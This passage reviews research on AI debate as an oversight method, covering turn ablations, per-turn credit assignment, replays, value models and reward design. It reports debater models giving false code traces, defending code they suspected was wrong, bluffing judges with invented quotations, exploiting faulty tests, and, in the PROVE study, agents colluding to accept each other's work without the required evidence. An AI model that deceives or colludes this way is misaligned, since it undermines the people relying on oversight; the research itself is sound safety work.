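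According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. Bob must classify Alice's answers better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check Bob's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without hearing from Bob, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With Bob in the debate, that rate fell to 16% to 31%. These figures come from an AI reviewer's reading of the transcripts. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful ones were also the most capable, so the two conditions may partly reflect general ability.

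The value of Bob's turn also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from full debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because the larger judge was better at assessing Alice's defence without Bob, not because debate had become worse.

This fits the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge. But Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge gained nothing from extra turns, so weakness alone doesn't make them useful. Their debaters hadn't been trained against the judge, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their result concerns labels at test time and doesn't measure what rebuttals contribute during training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two possibilities: rebuttals may add nothing, or current models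 may not yet be able to use them but could learn to through training.

### What removing a turn can show

A turn ablation removes one kind of turn from many debates and compares the verdicts. It estimates

average effect = average of (result with the turn − result without it)

If a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each debate contributes 1, 0 or −1. Gains in some debates can therefore cancel losses in others.

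Elasky and colleagues report how many verdicts changed when they added the later speeches, and how much the error rate changed. From these two figures, we can calculate how many verdicts went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

| Judge | Debates | Verdicts changed | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
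| Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

For Qwen3-4B, the average effect is almost zero even though the verdict changed in 13% of debates. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer differently when asked the same question twice. In the other debates, the later speeches changed the verdict, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, and these effects nearly cancel out in the average.

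Even a changed verdict doesn't identify a decisive move, because the ablation compares a speech with silence, not with the best speech the debater could have made. Elasky and colleagues also removed all the later speeches by both debaters at once, so their experiment can't separate the effect of Alice's replies from the effect of Bob's.

The comparison between two-turn and three-turn training is harder still to apply to a single debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a separate model for each format, so everything the models wrote differed, including Alice's solutions. The three-turn format worked better with a weakened judge, but the result doesn't show which rebuttals helped. They also played versions of Alice from one stage of training against versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later stages. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for about the first 25%.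 These matches measure each player's progress separately, but they don't identify a decisive turn either.

One of Elasky and colleagues' examples runs counter to the average result. Alice wrote a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but her program rejected a request only if s was below n. Elasky and colleagues credit Bob with pointing out this bound, but in the full transcript he finds no bugs in his opening assessment. The bound appears only in his next speech, in draft reasoning that seems to have been included by accident. There he notices that the program may fail, then decides to defend it because he has already agreed with Alice. The judge tests n = 3 and s = 3, gets a tree whose sum is 5, and marks both debaters wrong.

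The judge may have taken the idea from Bob's draft or found it independently. If the draft helped, the useful passage came after the opening, in the part where the ablation found almost no value on average. Penalizing Bob for his wrong verdict would discourage both the sentences in which he identified the bug and his decision to ignore it.

### When a critique names a line or a test case

Free-form debate has no rule that narrows the dispute, but Bob can narrow it himself. In one of Kenton and colleagues' debates, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression that depends on a quantity E. She took the smallest possible E to be about 3.62, which gave a minimum of about 15.86. Bob replied that E could not take that value, because a cubic equation in her solution would then have one real root instead of the three it needed. The judge checked this claim, found it true and ruled for Bob without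 working out the actual minimum, which is about 15.97.

This is close to the last step of a recursive debate. The critique is also a more precise label than the verdict, since Alice's earlier algebra was correct and her mistake was to assume that E could be 3.62. The reward didn't use this information and applied to the whole solution.

The critique has to identify a place for the judge to check, and small steps alone didn't provide that benefit. Kenton and colleagues also tried making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, without Bob as her opponent. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

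Nothing forces the judge to check the place Bob names, however. Elasky and colleagues describe a debate in which Alice's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. Bob named this input, though he wrongly said that the program would print 0. Running the program once would have settled the dispute, but the judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero. It approved the program with 99% confidence.

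A specific critique can also be false. In another debate, Bob traced a correct program line by line but left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When Alice pointed out the missing step, he repeated the same trace. Bob rejected a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic debates. Elasky and colleagues think false code traces are easier to make convincing because the judge doesn't run the program.

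A failed test proves that a program is wrong, though it may not show which line caused the failure. Finding a faulty line shows where the reasoning went wrong, but the final answer may still be right. In pilot debates on maths problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. A judge who has to rule on the final answer may then need to solve the whole problem, even after Bob has found a real error. Kenton and colleagues note the same difficulty in their own experiment.

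Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for testable claims. For code, a trainer could run the input Bob names and reward his critique according to the result, whatever the judge decided. This would have penalized his false trace and supported his objection about zero, except for his mistake about the output. The expected output must also be correct. Elasky and colleagues' automated check of BigCodeBench flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 programming tasks, including tests that rejected valid programs. A critic that learned to exploit such tests would be rewarded for objecting to correct code.

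## Estimating what each turn contributed when no rule marks it

A trainer can check Bob's claim about a program by running it, but most arguments contain nothing to run. For those, the trainer has to estimate how much each turn changed the result. The trainer can track the judge's opinion from turn to turn, replay the debate from different points, or train a model to predict the verdict from a partial debate.

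### Crediting changes in the judge's opinion

Suppose the judge states the probability that Alice is right before the debate (p₀) and after each of its T turns (p₁ to p_T). The credit for turn t is the change p_t − p_{t−1}, with the sign reversed for Bob. The intermediate probabilities cancel when the changes are added up:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

If the last probability, p_T, is also the verdict, as when Alice's reward is her share of the judge's votes, the changes add up to the verdict minus the starting probability. If the judge has to answer yes or no, the verdict adds one more change, from p_T to 1 or 0.

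Collecting the probabilities from a language model takes little compute. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change? (2026)* measures debate participants' opinions before each turn by turning off their reasoning, asking for a single-letter answer and reading the probability of each option. The same method would work for a judge.

In the following four-turn debate, the judge starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.20.

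| Turn | Probability that Alice is right | Change | Speaker's credit from this change | Speaker's credit from this change and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | | |
| 1, Alice | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| 2, Bob | 0.35 | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| 3, Alice | 0.40 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 4, Bob | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Alice loses and the changes add up to −0.30, but her own two turns get a total credit of +0.25. If her claim in turn 1 exposed her to Bob's reply, her credit doesn't reflect that. Suppose that in another debate she argues more carefully and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.60, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. She ends in a much better position, but her turns get only +0.15, so training on these credits would favour the way she argued in the debate she lost.

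This problem doesn't arise for a model working alone. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) credit an agent's turns with changes of this kind and point out that the total depends only on the first and last values, so useless extra steps can't raise it. In a debate, this holds only for the two debaters' changes combined, so a swing against Alice can still raise her own total if she then reverses it.

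The last column of the table fixes this by adding all later changes to each turn's credit. Alice's first turn then gets 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. But each turn's credit is now the final verdict minus the judge's opinion before that turn, so it is no longer local. Bob's +0.50 for turn 2 includes whatever he achieved in turn 4.

Both versions also reward persuasion whether or not it is honest. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob easily swayed their judge. If he uses an invented quotation to move the judge from 0.70 to 0.35, he earns the same as he would for a real refutation that moved it that far.

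A remark can also matter long before it affects the judge's opinion. Suppose Alice says in turn 1 that "the iceberg" means only the ice, and the judge's opinion doesn't change. In turn 4 Bob uses her definition to show that her argument contradicts itself, and the probability falls by 0.40. The change at turn 1 is zero, although that remark made the refutation possible.

Tao and colleagues deal with delayed effects by averaging the change at each turn with the changes at the next few turns. Their main setting covers three turns, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. In the table, this would lower Alice's credit for turn 1 from +0.20 to about −0.02. But the window ends at turn 3, so it would still miss the effect of her definition. Widening the window may not fix this. In their experiments, moderate windows raised accuracy on one benchmark from 30.0% to as much as 35.6%, but the widest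 lowered it to 28.9%, probably because it credited turns with later progress they contributed little to.

### Replaying the debate from a chosen turn

A trainer can estimate what a turn contributed from how the debate usually ends, instead of asking the judge for an opinion halfway through. The trainer gives the debaters the record up to just before the turn, has them finish the debate many times, and then does the same with the record up to just after it. The estimate is the difference between Alice's win rates in the two sets of replays. It can capture the effect of Alice's definition of "the iceberg" at turn 1, as long as Bob exploits that definition in some of the replays.

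The method requires returning to an earlier point in the debate, which is easy with language models because the whole state of the debate is text. *TPPO (2026)* tracks the progress of a single model's reasoning this way, replaying from a fixed set of points along each response.

A single replay ends in a win or a loss. If Alice wins with probability p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With n replays from each side of the turn, the difference between the two win rates therefore has a standard error of at most

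√(1/(4n) + 1/(4n)) = 1/√(2n)

A common standard for detecting a difference is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. The true difference then has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 10 percentage points,

0.10 = 2.8 / √(2n), so n = 2.8² / (2 × 0.10²) ≈ 392

That is about 784 replays for one turn. Neighbouring turns can share the replays run from the point between them, so a four-turn debate would need about 1,570 replays, plus repeated votes on the complete record. Detecting a difference half as large, 5 percentage points, would take four times as many.

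Training can work with far fewer replays. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, trained models on maths problems with nine replays from each step of a solution. The standard error of a difference can then be as large as 24 points, which makes the estimate for any one step almost useless, but the estimates are unbiased and their errors average out over thousands of solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each training iteration took up to twice as long as with the standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. One or three replays also worked, though less well than nine.

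A trainer can also choose where to replay. *TreeHCA (2026)* searches a finished episode for a drop in a score, which may mark a consequential decision, and generates alternatives from that point. On average across seven question-answering benchmarks, it outperformed every method it was compared with.

In debate, replays measure a turn's value against the present opponent, and running more of them only makes that measurement more precise. Suppose Alice wins 60% of replays from before her turn. She then makes a false claim that Bob could refute, but he finds the refutation only 5% of the time. If she loses when he finds it and wins 80% of the other debates, her win rate is now 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. The false claim's estimated contribution is therefore +0.16, even though under perfect play it might have turned a winning position into a losing one.

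A trainer could give Bob many attempts at his reply and keep the best. If each has a 5% chance of containing the refutation, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of finding it. Someone still has to recognise the best reply, and if the judge chooses it, the search will also find the most effective bluff. If Bob never finds the refutation, as with an obfuscated argument, extra attempts don't help.

### Training a model to predict the verdict

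A value model predicts the final verdict from a partial debate, without replays. The trainer credits each turn with the resulting change in the prediction. Training the model requires only finished debates. If R is the verdict and v₁ to v_T are the predictions at T points in a debate, training minimizes the average of (v_t − R)².

The value model is trained to predict the verdict, so it also learns the judge's errors. If the judge tends to favor capital letters, the model's prediction for Alice rises whenever she uses them, even in a debate where the judge would have ignored them. Replays have the same problem to some extent because the same judge decides them, but they use the judge's verdict on the debate in question.

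Value models are also poor at telling one turn from another. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and used 256 replays to estimate which was best. For most of training, PPO's value model picked the best step about as often as random guessing would. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which by the usual measure meant it was well trained.

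Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. Every point in an episode has the same target R, so the error splits into two parts, where v̄ is the average prediction:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The second part penalizes any variation in the predictions within the episode. Suppose Alice loses, so R = 0, and the model predicts 0.50, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.40 before the four turns. Its average squared error is 0.256. If it had predicted 0.4875 every time, the error would have been 0.238, but every turn would have appeared to contribute nothing. Over enough debates, accurate predictions still have the lowest error. The penalty matters when the model can't yet distinguish good positions from bad ones, because a constant prediction is then safer.

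Li, Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by training the value model on only three widely spaced points per response. The model's squared error, measured against replays, fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response and by 21% near the end. In a debate, the ends of turns would be natural points to use. *VETTA (2026)* predicts the value of each turn separately from the value of each token.

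### When separate credit beats a terminal reward

Tao and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison. They trained models to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, with up to 60 searches or other actions per question. One group learned from the final result alone through GRPO, while the other also received credit for each action. Both groups had the same starting models, training questions, tools and final reward.

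| Model | Terminal reward only | With credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 32.5 | 38.1 |

These are average scores over four benchmarks, three of which used the open web. Tao and colleagues credited an action by measuring how much it raised the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gave to the correct answer. The credit depended on the share of the remaining gap that the action closed, so cutting a gap from 0.2 to 0.1 counted for much more than cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0. Training also kept the terminal reward, and weighting the extra credit too heavily removed most of its benefit.

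The result doesn't carry over directly to debate, because the trainer had to know the correct answer and the documents were not adapted to mislead the model. Each variation of the design also had only one training run, so small differences between variations may be due to chance.

*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen language model to label each turn by whether it obeyed the task's rules, used the available information properly, and made progress. Fixed rules then turned the labels into credit. For example, an agent that had to remove a song from every playlist removed it from one playlist but overlooked another it had already seen. It received +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, a total of −0.1. A turn that broke a core rule could receive at most −0.9. The method outperformed GRPO by 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 9.9 points with a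 9-billion-parameter model. A debate turn that finds a real flaw but misquotes the opponent needs this kind of mixed assessment. However, debaters would learn to argue in ways that earned favourable labels, just as they learn to argue in ways that win a judge's approval.

How much separate credit helps depends on how many turns matter. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn routine if the available choices all lead to the same distribution of results. Routine turns add noise to a terminal reward but no information. If a share ρ of the turns matter, perfect turn-level credit improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. When the value estimates have errors that add noise of variance σ², the factor is proportional to

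1 / √(ρ + σ²)

If one turn in 25 matters, this figure is 5 with perfect estimates but only 2.5 when σ² is 0.12. In a simple game with a known share of routine turns, turn-level credit and terminal reward needed about the same number of training steps when every turn mattered, but terminal reward needed about twice as many when only one turn in 51 did. The game didn't involve language-model agents, and the step counts leave out the replays that produced the estimates. The result still suggests that turn-level credit would gain little in a debate of two or three turns and more in a long, repetitive one.

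The scores also have to stay separate. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents (2025)* distinguishes rewards given at each turn from the same rewards merged into a single reward at the end.

*MARSHAL (2025)* comes closer to debate among methods for training opponents. It trains language models on games against themselves, adds up the turn-level rewards, and compares each sum only with those of players in the same role. Liu and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with terminal rewards. Separate averages for each role would matter in debate too, since Bob has an easier job than Alice whenever her answer is wrong.

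### Different rewards for different kinds of turn

Two recent systems assign rewards by rule instead of estimating them. In both, several models exchange messages, though neither system is a two-sided debate before a judge.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (*PROVE*, November 2026) trained pairs of agents to check each other's work. In each of ten episodes, both agents solved a task with tools, exchanged short messages, and accepted or rejected the other's answer. They were allowed to accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's work, which was usually far too long to send. After each episode, they learned whether their verdicts matched the facts. About 87% of the answers were right, so an agent that followed the rule was repeatedly told that it had been wrong to reject. The agents wrote private reflections on this feedback, and soon both accepted without the log, which Luo and colleagues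 call collusion.

Training uses a different reward for each kind of turn:

| Turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict with the complete log | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
| Verdict without the log | 0 for rejecting, −1 for accepting |
| Message | Average of the two agents' verdict rewards in that episode |
| Reflection | The agent's verdict reward in the next episode |
| Work on its own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

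The trainer runs the same sequence of tasks four times and compares each turn with the corresponding turn in the other runs:

advantage = (reward − average for that turn) / (standard deviation for that turn)

A correct rejection can earn positive credit even if the agents collude in every other episode. But if all four runs make the same mistake, the advantage is zero and nothing discourages the mistake. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

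Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% on new task sequences, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a shorter comparison, removing the separate reward for the agents' own tasks raised collusion from 8.3% to 25.0% and lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8%. Luo and colleagues diagrammed a version with one reward for the whole interaction but didn't train it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from turn-level credit and how much from rewarding evidence instead of correct guesses.

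The reflection reward handles a delayed effect without estimation because the designers knew which later decision a reflection would influence. In free-form debate, nobody knows in advance which later turn a remark will affect.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, published in September, has three language models answer the same question over three rounds. The models cooperate, and each can read earlier answers before writing a new one. A small separate model decides which earlier answers each of them gets to see. Training changes only this small model, which earns a reward for every decision to keep or remove an answer:

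| Reader's answer before and after the decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2a |
| Right, then wrong | −2a |
| Right both times | +a for removing; ka for keeping, with k between −1 and 1 |
| Wrong both times | −a/(N − 1), where N is the number of models |

The scale a is 1 for the first set of decisions and 1.5 for the second, which is closer to the final answer. Each decision also receives a discounted share of the rewards for later decisions it affects, with one discount within a round and another between rounds.

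The method reached 68.17% on difficult maths problems, compared with 65.67% when every model saw every answer. On two other benchmarks it gained 1.2 and 2.7 points. The evidence for the reward design itself is weak. In a separate test, the full design scored 65.17%, using the same scale in both rounds scored 64.67%, and plain rewards of +1 and −1 scored 64.33%. Results varied by about 2 to 3 points between runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Computing the rewards also requires the correct answer, which the trainer won't have for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

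### Scoring the claims of a recursive debate

In a free-form debate, an estimator has to use everything said so far to predict who will win. In a recursive debate, each round has a definite claim, so the trainer can instead estimate how likely that claim is to be true. In the midpoint protocol, this is the probability that Alice would win under perfect play.

In the sum of eight numbers, Bob's wrong choice in the first round moves the dispute from a false claim to a true one, so a perfect estimate would rise from 0 to 1 there and stay at 1. That choice would get a credit of −1 and every other turn would get 0. These credits match the label from rerunning the computation.

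An estimator given only the claim also can't be swayed by the speeches around it. Claims in ordinary language are harder to judge in isolation, because the meaning of a phrase such as "the iceberg" may depend on what a debater said earlier. Isolating the claim doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, where every subclaim looks equally likely to be false.

Replays would work less well early in training, when Bob may still be guessing. If he guesses, he has a one in eight chance of winning the debate about the sum. Choosing the false half first raises this to one in four, and choosing the true half lowers it to zero, so a few dozen replays would usually reveal the difference. In a computation of a million steps, the right first choice raises his chance only from one in a million to two in a million. Even after the right choice, a trainer would need about 1.5 million replays to have a 95% chance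 of seeing him win once.

A value model trained on the verdicts of those debates would make a similar mistake: it would rate long false claims as safe for Alice, because she wins almost every time. Avoiding this would require labels for the claims themselves. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid needing such labels by comparing Bob's probabilities from one round to the next. Sums and other short computations would make an easy first test, because a trainer could rerun them to get labels and compare each estimator's credits with those labels.
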